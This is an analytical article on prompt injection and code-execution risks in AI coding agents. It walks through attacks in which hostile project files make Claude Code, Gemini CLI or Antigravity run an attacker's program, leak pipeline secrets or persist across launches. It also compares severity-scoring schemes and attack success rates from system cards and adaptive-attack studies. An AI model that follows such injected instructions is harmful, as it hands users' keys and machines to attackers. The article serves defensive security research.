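Many companies run coding agents in automated pipelines, which carry out a set of jobs whenever somebody proposes a change to a project. Claude Code has an official GitHub add-on for this. No person is present when these pipelines run, so the trust dialog never appears.

Utevsky tried the attack on a pipeline he controlled, which ran Claude Code on a proposed change containing a hostile server. Within seconds of the job starting, the server had sent the pipeline's stored secrets, including a fake key he had planted, to an outside address. A real pipeline may hold the keys for publishing a company's software. Anthropic's guide confirms that in such sessions Claude Code can't show its approval prompt and loads a project's servers without asking. The guide also describes several ways to stop the servers from loading.

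Google treated a very similar behaviour in Gemini CLI as a vulnerability. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the April advisory in a public database, explains that Gemini CLI automatically trusted any folder when it ran without a user. A stranger's proposed change could therefore include its own configuration and run code. The advisory gives a combined score of 10.0 to this flaw and a second one, which let the agent ignore its list of permitted commands in one mode. Google fixed both, although it knew the new version would break some customers' pipelines. Gemini CLI now ignores a project's configuration in a pipeline until the operator marks the folder as trusted.

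Anthropic could answer that the operator gave permission by installing the agent in the pipeline. That is true in a sense, and Google's fix also relies on the operator's permission. An operator who handles strangers' changes can read Google's advice, mark the folder as trusted and still get attacked. But Google's fix requires the operator to make a decision that refers to the risk, whereas an operator using Claude Code can take on the same risk without being asked about it. If the trust dialog is what makes an attack count as a permitted action, it's hard to see what does so where there is no dialog.

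### How carefully people say yes

Anthropic has published the best evidence on how much attention users pay to permission prompts, and it suggests they often pay little. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts that ask before a command or an edit. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

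A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. A better measure is how often users refuse dangerous commands, which Anthropic also tested. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

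These testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on their own machines. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, which caught far more of the same commands. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the attacks, so developers could catch three times as many and still approve most of them.

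In real use, about a quarter of interactive sessions begin in the mode that skips all permission prompts. Nearly half of active users of the terminal version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

The study tested prompts about single commands, not the trust dialog, and nobody seems to have measured how well users understand that dialog. The dialog appears once per folder, usually at the start of a session, so fatigue from earlier prompts in that session should matter less. The early-session result is therefore probably the closest comparison, and five in six testers still approved the dangerous command. Those testers could also read the command, while users facing Claude Code's trust dialog can't see which program will start.

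People do push back when they have something meaningful to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of those rejections are surely about the plan's quality rather than safety. Still, the gap suggests that a prompt's content and frequency affect how carefully people answer it.

Anthropic published the August figures one day after Immersive Labs published Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic argues alongside the figures that users often approve prompts by reflex, but in the refusal it treats a single approval, months old, as covering a stranger's later code. These positions are compatible if the boundary only determines who is responsible, but they are much harder to reconcile if it is supposed to keep users safe.

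Anthropic's automated reviewer also applies a narrower idea of consent, with instructions to treat whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" hasn't agreed to let it delete branches from the shared server. By that standard, approving a folder would hardly authorise a particular program that the dialog didn't name. But the reviewer wouldn't help against TrustFall, because it checks the actions the model requests, and the hostile server starts without a request.

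### Trusting hostile code

The vendors reply to much of this, with good reason, that no product can protect a person who trusts hostile code. Even if Anthropic made every change Utevsky asks for, the attacker could move the same program into the project's tests. Running tests is routine, so a developer who trusted the project would sooner or later ask the agent to run them, and would approve the command if asked. The attacker's program would then start with the same rights as before. A better dialog would close only one route into the machine of someone who has already decided to run the project's code.

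The reply is weaker for people who haven't decided whether to trust the project. A careful developer might want the agent to read a project first and report whether it looks safe, as the agents in the AI Now Institute's test were doing when they ran an attacker's commands. Immersive Labs points out that a user who declines Claude Code's dialog can't use it in that folder. The developer therefore has to declare the project trustworthy before the agent can help check it.

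Antigravity is a coding tool that Google built on VS Code. A VS Code user can refuse to trust a folder and still do most kinds of work. When researchers at Mindgard, an AI security company, refused in Antigravity, the agent never finished loading. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) argues that trust in such a product is more an entry requirement than a choice. If people must agree before they can use a product, their agreement is poor evidence that they weighed the danger.

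The reply also doesn't apply to most prompt injections. The user in the PyCronos attack hadn't trusted the stranger who filed the bug report. To call that attack permitted, a vendor would have to make the broader claim that anyone who lets an agent act without asking accepts whatever it is led to do.

Google made nearly the same claim in its list of known issues for Antigravity, which Mindgard quotes. Google acknowledged there that hostile text in source code could make the agent execute commands. It didn't want reports of this if the agent was allowed to run commands without asking, but invited them if the user had turned automatic commands off. The rule is clear and gives users a setting they can rely on. However, the default setting let the agent decide when to ask, so Google was treating people who had never changed the setting as having accepted the risk.

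Google has also relied on warnings. In 2025 the security company Tracebit found that Gemini CLI could run commands without showing them to the user. Google responded, according to SC Media, that its security model centres on sandboxing and that anyone working without a sandbox sees a permanent red warning. Tracebit noted that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default. Google fixed the flaw anyway, about a month after receiving the report.

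Mindgard's own finding is a test case for how far a user's permission extends. A hostile project included instructions for Antigravity's agent, which followed them when the user sent any message, even "hi". The agent copied the attacker's settings from the project into a folder that Antigravity reads whenever it starts. From then on, the attacker's program ran at every launch, whichever project the user opened, even after the user reinstalled Antigravity. The attack worked even with automatic commands turned off, the situation in which Google had asked for reports.

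Google closed the report after two days as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and referred Mindgard to the list of known issues. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. After Mindgard published its account on 25 November 2025, Google said it had passed the problem to the product team, though its first impression was that the flaw wasn't severe enough for a reward.

The first ruling is hard to defend on the vendors' own terms. A user who trusts a folder has at most permitted what happens during work on that project. The user has no reason to think, from the question, that the answer will apply to every other project or remain in effect after they remove the software.

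### What a ruling changes

The attacker's program does the same things whatever the vendor decides to call it. The ruling affects what happens next for everyone else.

The flaw that Anthropic accepted received a public identifier, CVE-2025-59536, and an advisory, which Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* reproduces. Standard automatic updates delivered the fix to users who had them, and the advisory told the rest to update. It also thanked the researcher, who had reported the flaw through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Google's advisory on Gemini CLI told customers which versions were safe, asked them to review their pipelines, and credited two researchers who had reported through Google's rewards programme. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists that flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

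TrustFall led to no patch and no CVE. Companies commonly check their software against public CVE lists, and those checks won't flag a Claude Code installation for starting a hostile server. The flaw also has no official severity score, so it is missing from score comparisons, however much an attacker could do with it. Researchers have less reason to look for similar problems if they expect vendors to reject their reports without paying.

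Vendors may still change a product after declining a report, or for their own reasons. Utevsky tested version 2.1.129 of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's guide, versions before 2.1.207 applied one kind of advance approval even in folders the user had never trusted, while later versions apply it only after the trust dialog. The change enforces Anthropic's existing boundary more strictly, but a project the user has accepted can still use the TrustFall route.

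Users have to take their own precautions in the meantime. Utevsky recommends a machine-wide policy, which a downloaded project can't override, to stop projects from approving their own servers. He also advises companies not to let Claude Code run unattended on strangers' proposed changes. Immersive Labs tells developers to treat an agent's configuration files as programs and read them before switching branches. Utevsky says anyone who has already run Claude Code on outside projects without the machine-wide policy should assume that an attacker may have gotten in, and should replace every password and key the agent could reach.

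## The case for scores made for agents

Two companies can run the same coding agent, with the same flaw, and face very different losses if it is hijacked. Suppose both use it to sort the issues that strangers file on a public project. At one company, the agent has a shell on a server that holds the keys for publishing the company's software. It remembers earlier sessions, and nobody approves its commands. An attacker who hijacks it could send a tampered release to every customer. At the other company, the agent works in a sandbox that contains no keys, and a person approves each command, so an attacker might only be able to read issues that are already public.

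The CVSS base score is the same for both companies because it measures the flaw, not the installation. Supporters of scores made for agents think it leaves out most of what determines the harm: how much the agent can do alone, which tools and memory it has, and which other agents act on its output.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defends a limited version of this view. It calls CVSS "perfectly suitable" for security flaws in a live AI system, but not for harm to users that emerges from the system as a whole, as when untrusted data enters through one tool and causes harm elsewhere. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) makes a similar criticism about skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. A skill that reads files and a skill that sends messages may each be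 harmless, but together they can leak the files. CVSS version 4.0 doesn't account for such combinations, or for how easily a skill's instructions could hijack an agent.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports that skills with command injection averaged only 4.16 on CVSS 4.0, and those with prompt injection 3.57. These averages are weaker evidence against CVSS than they look. Amazon's shell-tool flaw scored 7.5 under the same version, so a skill that lets an attacker run any command shouldn't score near 4. Either many of these skills allowed much less than that, or somebody scored them too low, as CISA seems to have done with MS-Agent.

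### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

The fifth entry, ASI05, has "RCE" in its title. TechRepublic summarises it as agents generating or running unsafe code or commands "without proper isolation or review". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists crafted prompts or poisoned inputs as the triggers, and unsafe generated code, shell commands and unsafe deserialization as the results. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds an object from stored data and may run code hidden in it. Palo Alto Networks' description covers only attacks, but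 TechRepublic's would also cover the agent that deleted a developer's folder by mistake.

The entries on the list overlap. The PyCronos issue was a goal hijacking that led to unexpected code execution, and the booby-trapped package was a supply-chain attack that led to the same result. A team can use the list to check that it hasn't forgotten a type of attack, but the list doesn't include severity ratings.

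### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to supply those severities. OWASP presented a draft at a conference in November 2025. At the time, it expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). The current specification is version 0.8, which Huang dates to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

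The system treats an agent's abilities as amplifiers of an ordinary flaw. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection that scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. The same flaw is worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts from the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score and adds part of the distance that remains to 10:

```
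Risk gap = 10 − CVSS base score
AARS     = Risk gap × (Factor sum ÷ 10) × Threat multiplier
AIVSS    = (CVSS base score + AARS) × Mitigation factor
```

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount added for the agent's abilities. The factor sum is the total of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because prompt injections are often written in plain language, so an attacker can easily reuse a demonstration.

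The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. To count as strong, a defence must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

### The same agent scored twice

The two companies' agents are a convenient test. A stranger can attack either one by filing an issue, and the product runs on a schedule, so the base score is calculated on the assumption that nobody has to click. With total impact on one system, the CVSS 4.0 score is 9.3. The table summarises OWASP's criteria for the ten factors and gives a reasonable rating for each installation.

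| Factor | Rated 0 if | Rated 1 if | Broad rights | Confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone on live systems | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | It has none, or read-only ones | It has broad, powerful tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | Only structured input controls it | Plain language drives its actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
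| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same action | Its actions vary, with weak guards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can trace its reasons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | Its memory lasts across sessions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It belongs to a complex group | 0.5 | 0 |
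| Self-modification | Its setup never changes | It can alter its tools or run code | 1 | 1 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **8.5** | **4.5** |

A demonstration exists, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The first company has no real defences, and the second has tested its sandbox thoroughly enough for it to count as a strong defence.

| Step | Broad rights | Confined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk gap | 10 − 9.3 = 0.7 | 10 − 9.3 = 0.7 |
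| AARS | 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.97 = 0.577 | 0.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 0.306 |
| Base score plus AARS | 9.877 | 9.606 |
| Mitigation factor | × 1.00 | × 0.67 |
| AIVSS | 9.9 (Critical) | 6.4 (Medium) |

The final scores are far enough apart to be useful, but the ten factors contribute very little to the difference. Without the mitigation factor, the confined agent would score 9.6. Its owner removed its autonomy, shortened its memory and cut it off from other agents, and these changes together lowered the score by 0.3. The other 3.2 points of the difference came from the mitigation factor, which reflects a single judgement that the defences were strong.

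That judgement is hard to make for an approval step. In Anthropic's test, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so a company that relied on approval alone could hardly claim a validated defence. With partial mitigation, the confined agent scores 8.0 (High). It would still get a 0 for autonomy, because that factor depends on whether a person is involved, not on how carefully they review the commands.

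### A score near 10 has no room to rise

The factors matter so little here because AIVSS can only fill the gap between the base score and 10, and remote code execution usually starts near 10. A base score of 9.3 can rise by at most 0.7 points, however autonomous the agent is. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gets an agent to infect a company's internal systems, and the score rises from 9.4 to 9.9.

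AIVSS can raise the scores of minor flaws much more. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no relevant tools, and the flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1, or High, on AIVSS. The difference between its score and the tool-misuse agent's shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.8. All ten of OWASP's examples are rated High or Critical on AIVSS, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4.

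The unprotected assistant also scores higher than the confined shell agent, at 7.1 to 6.4. If both had strong defences, the assistant would score 4.7, so the gap partly reflects different assumptions about defences. But no flaw in a strongly defended agent can score above 6.7, even if it lets an attacker run commands, because strong defences multiply the score by 0.67 and the maximum is 10. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

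When a low CVSS score becomes a high AIVSS score, OWASP sensibly recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of concentrating on a patch. This advice suits shell agents even better, since a shell tool often has no defect to patch. But the score increases least for shell agents, so the increase wouldn't show that they need these restrictions.

An earlier version of AIVSS, 0.5, averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the two multipliers. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used that version to score threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay for things. One threat, the reuse of a signed payment authorisation, scored 8.9 on CVSS but only 6.3 on AIVSS. The same inputs give 9.3 in version 0.8, which moves the threat from Medium to Critical without any change in what an attacker could do, although OWASP has since replaced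 one of the ten factors.

The old formula separated the two installations better. Before adjusting for defences, it would give the agent with broad rights 8.6 and the confined one 6.7. But it could also give an agent a lower score than the flaw itself, which makes little sense if an agent's abilities amplify flaws. OWASP fixed this, but the factors now barely affect the scores of severe flaws.

### Ratings by eye

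An assessor has to judge each factor from a short description, and OWASP's own ratings show how much room those descriptions leave for interpretation. In one example, an employee plants false information in a database that a company's publicity agent consults. OWASP gives the agent the full point for self-modification on the grounds that it changes its own context by retrieving from the database, which most engineers would call reading. The tool-misuse agent gets only half a point for the same factor, even though it can run code, which is one of the criteria for a full point.

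These choices can change the severity band. The publicity agent scores 8.9, and half a point more on any factor would raise its score to 9.1, which is Critical. The assessor may also count the same fact twice. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the multi-agent factor, and it also raises the CVSS score, which counts harm to other systems.

Aviv and colleagues tested whether independent scorers agree. One rater had scored 48 threats to the payment protocol. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated 25 of those threats between them, 15 each. The eight chose values for the CVSS metrics and the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the scores and compared the resulting severity bands with the first rater's.

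The raters had an easier task than most assessors face. The questionnaire specified how each system was set up, the raters practised on two examples, and the researchers had added rules for the vaguest factors, including self-modification. In version 0.5, half a point on one factor also changed the score by only about 0.24, while the Medium band is three points wide, so raters could disagree about several factors and still end up in the same band. The test involved payment threats and the old formula, so it is weak evidence of how consistently people would score shell agents with version 0.8.

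CVSS scoring is inconsistent too. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 professional users and found that they rated attack vector, user interaction and scope inconsistently, even for common flaws. These metrics caused most of the problems with agents' scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) links such differences partly to the type of organisation doing the scoring. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a report that the bounty platform Huntr scored 8.1 and NVD scored 3.5.

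Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* cites inconsistent scoring as a reason to move beyond CVSS. Lakera is an AI security company, and one of its staff contributed to AIVSS. Moving to AIVSS would not remove the inconsistency, because an AIVSS score starts with a CVSS score. Scorers who disagree about attack vector or user interaction would still disagree, and they would have ten more judgements to make.

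Another objection is that OWASP's AIVSS formula subtracts, adds and multiplies ordinal scores. Ordinal scores, such as those from CVSS, rank flaws without measuring the distance between them, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4. For this reason, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool that uses the ten factors, sorts CVSS scores into groups instead of doing arithmetic on them. OWASP itself warns assessors not to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent.

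### What CVSS can already adjust

CVSS can already distinguish two installations through its environmental metrics, which adjust the base score using facts about a company's own machines. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that these metrics also reflect how much the affected system matters to the organisation.

These metrics account for an agent's confinement quite well. If a hijacker could do only limited damage inside the sandbox, the analyst sets all three impacts to Low, and the CVSS 4.0 score drops from 9.3 to 6.9. If the sandbox holds nothing worth stealing or breaking and nothing can get out, the impacts are None and the score is 0. The AIVSS score for this flaw can't go below 6.2, no matter how good the sandbox is.

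Several of the ten factors also have counterparts in CVSS. An approval step affects the rating for user interaction, and links to other agents affect the rating for harm to other systems. Memory fits less well, because injected text that stays in an agent's memory may cause trouble weeks later. An analyst could record this as a loss of integrity but might never think to look for it. The factors are therefore useful as a list of questions about an agent, even for someone who scores it with CVSS.

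A vendor's published CVSS score leaves out the environmental metrics because they depend on facts only the customer knows. Supporters of AIVSS could raise this as an objection to CVSS, but AIVSS needs the same facts from the customer. A security team with time to rate ten factors for each agent also has time to correct a few CVSS metrics.

### Who uses AIVSS

AIVSS has a small following so far. Aviv and colleagues used it to pick out the eight most serious of their 48 threats. OWASP has published a mapping between AIVSS and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIVSS contributors include employees of Amazon, Google and American Express, but those companies don't necessarily score flaws with it. Microsoft, Amazon and CISA all used CVSS for the five flaws compared earlier.

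OWASP's better-known risk list isn't independent support for the scoring system, because OWASP acknowledges that it derived the list largely from the risk categories in AIVSS. In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank those categories by severity. They put access control violations first and tool misuse, the main category for unexpected code execution, in the upper middle. The average ratings differed by no more than 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but it could equally mean that the contributors had trouble telling which were worse.

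A second scale can also cause confusion, because AIVSS uses the same 0-to-10 range and band names as CVSS, but OWASP warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. A manager who sees a 7.1 for an assistant that gives wrong answers and a 6.5 for MS-Agent's shell tool could easily assign engineers to the wrong one.

### Decisions instead of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids the arithmetic altogether. It is a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to a recommended action. CISA's version asks four questions:

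- Is there evidence of exploitation? The answer can be none, a public demonstration, or active attacks.
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable software? This is the judgement on which CISA rated MS-Agent "partial" and Semantic Kernel "total".
- How badly would it affect the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

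The result is one of four labels. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner. Act means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

For both companies' agents, the flaw has a public demonstration, an attacker could automate the attack by filing issues on many projects, and a successful attacker controls the agent completely. The answers differ only on the last question, how much the agent affects essential work. The agent that can publish software does affect it and is labeled Attend, while the confined agent affects almost nothing and is labeled Track. If attackers began using the flaw, the first label would rise to Act and the second to Attend.

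SSVC separates the two agents using a single fact about each company, and its labels indicate how soon to respond. But none of its questions mentions approval steps, memory or sandboxes, so whoever answers the last question has to know how those affect the damage. The labels are also written for flaws that somebody can fix. If a shell agent acts on a stranger's bug report, the fix may be to remove its shell access.

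Decision trees haven't ended the confusion over ordinary software either. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and a fourth system on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement about which were most urgent. Some disagreement is natural, since a severity score and a forecast of attacks measure different things. The systems also grouped so many flaws under the same few labels or bands that teams would still have had to choose among them. EPSS also predicted attacks poorly. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that CISA later listed as exploited had an estimate above 50% beforehand, so the low estimate for Semantic Kernel's hotel-search flaw is only weak reassurance.

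OWASP is now drafting an SSVC method for agents, which it intends people to use with AIVSS. The method's decision tree could include questions about whether the agent has a shell, whether anyone has tested its sandbox and which keys it can reach. Those answers would be more useful to the two companies than the difference between scores of 9.6 and 9.9.

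## How often attackers succeed

The severity scores so far are based on the assumption that the attack works. That is usually reasonable for a buffer overflow, because a flawed program tends to handle the same input the same way each time. But a model may refuse an injected command, as Cursor did with the one in the PyCronos issue, or refuse it once and follow it on the next try. If a model refuses 99 of 100 injections, a score of 9.8 for an agent built on it can look exaggerated.

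Published success rates range from zero to more than 90%. Both the models and the tests vary a lot, and a rate means little unless you know how many attempts the attacker got and whether they could learn from failures.

### Rates from system cards

AI companies report tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The browser figures in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. The coding figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, and the one for Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog. Anthropic has released newer models since.

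| Model | Task | Added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Browsing | Off | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | Off | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browsing | Off | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Probably on | 0.41% |

For the browser test, Anthropic had professional attackers work on 129 web environments kept out of the models' training. Attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, and with safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A more capable model isn't always harder to fool. Mythos 5 is much stronger than Sonnet 5, but attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often.

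The coding tests are more relevant to remote code execution because coding agents usually have a shell. The attacker in these tests was an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the model. VentureBeat reported earlier that all 200 attempts against the older Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment without any safeguards. Opus 4.8 may be easier to fool, but it may equally have faced a better attacker, so rates from different cards are hard to compare.

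In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks worked, when an automated attacker typed them into the chat, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks, which were hidden in content that an agent processed. Two sibling models, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. A low rate for direct attacks therefore doesn't show that an agent can safely read files from strangers.

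The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks described as very strong had success rates as high as 92% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These models are from an older generation.

### Many attempts at one target

Most of the low success rates are averages across individual attempts. In a browser test of its earlier models, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and measured the share of all attempts that succeeded. An attacker who succeeded once in each environment and failed the other 99 times would have a published success rate of 1%, despite having beaten the agent in every environment.

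An attacker who needs only one success cares about the chance of getting at least one. If each attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

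Real attempts on a model aren't independent. The next table compares the formula with measurements that The Decoder and VentureBeat report for two older models. The second model had no added safeguards.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
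| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances, and the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate would still be 1%, but a hundred attempts at one of the resistant scenarios would all fail. Even so, repeated attempts greatly increased the attacker's chances against both models. Safeguards reduced the last figure only to 57.1%.

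Fable 5's 0.41% attack success rate in coding is hard to interpret for the same reason. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have broken about 56% of the scenarios at least once. The same rate could also come from repeated successes in a few scenarios, with most scenarios never broken. Gray Swan's general test is more informative because it measures how often attackers succeed within 15 attempts. That rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

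The defender may also react to repeated attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if its automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. When 2,000 people emailed an assistant to try to extract a secret, Google suspended an account involved because so many messages were arriving. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, reports that none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with written rules that included never running commands from emails. Willison was impressed, but he points out that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

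The average success rate is the right one to use for attackers who don't care whom they hit. If 10,000 agents read the same hostile README and the average rate is 1%, the attacker can expect to compromise about 100 machines without repeating the attack. Many of the agents run the same model, so they will tend to fail together, and the actual number could be far higher than 100 or zero.

### Attackers who adapt

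A fixed test replays attacks written in advance, while an adaptive attacker rewrites the attack after seeing how the agent responds. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested both approaches on agents in simulated office, banking, travel and chat settings. It used 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending an email. Software checked whether the agent had actually carried out the attacker's goal, so a false claim of having obeyed didn't count as a successful attack.

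Attacks that the researchers had tuned on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. The researchers then had a second model write attacks and improve them based on GPT-5's responses. These attacks worked about 5% of the time on average, and 30% of the time on a measure that allowed four attempts. Four attempts at 5% each couldn't produce 30%, so the two figures must count attempts differently. Testing GPT-5 only with the attacks from the small models would have made it look much safer than it was.

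Hofer and colleagues conclude that an attacker without access to the target model faces a meaningful barrier, but that barrier is low for commercial coding agents because anyone can install Claude Code or Codex and practise on their own machine, where no victim sees the failures. The victim may then see only the version that worked. An attack can also work on more than one leading agent. The AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire ran an attacker's program through Claude Code and then, without any changes, through Codex.

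Tests are also less varied than their size suggests. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the attacker splits the instructions across several documents or makes them take effect only under a certain condition. Most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of the possible range, and 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of the nine. When the researchers modified 40 existing cases to have different properties, some attacks that had originally failed succeeded. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed covered attacks that build up over several sessions, for example through an agent's memory.

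Public competitions may produce more varied attacks because entrants devise their own. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a large competition in indirect injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. These rival companies evidently regard indirect injection as a shared problem.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with indirect injections and kept them from Anthropic. It ran each scenario ten times on every model, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in mid-July 2026. Anthropic published the results on 7 August.

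| Agent | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Zero successes in 720 attempts is a very good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Ten runs of the same scenario are hardly independent, though. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and a true rate of 4% would produce zero successes about as often. Both calculations apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

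Trajectory Labs had tuned those attacks on Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported results. Every model therefore faced attacks that were new to it, which makes the comparison fairer, but none faced an attacker who adapted to it. The comparison with Codex may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

The test also provides little evidence of how well auto mode stops attacks. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

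Anthropic has better evidence of how often the automatic reviewer stops dangerous commands that reach it. In the study where 13.6% of testers refused such a command, the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, as a real attacker would, so Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't the miss rate in everyday use.

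Anthropic describes a successful attack in the Trajectory Labs test as one that could cause irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Its examples don't include running an attacker's program. The agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. The result is therefore good evidence about hostile web content but weaker evidence about hostile code projects.

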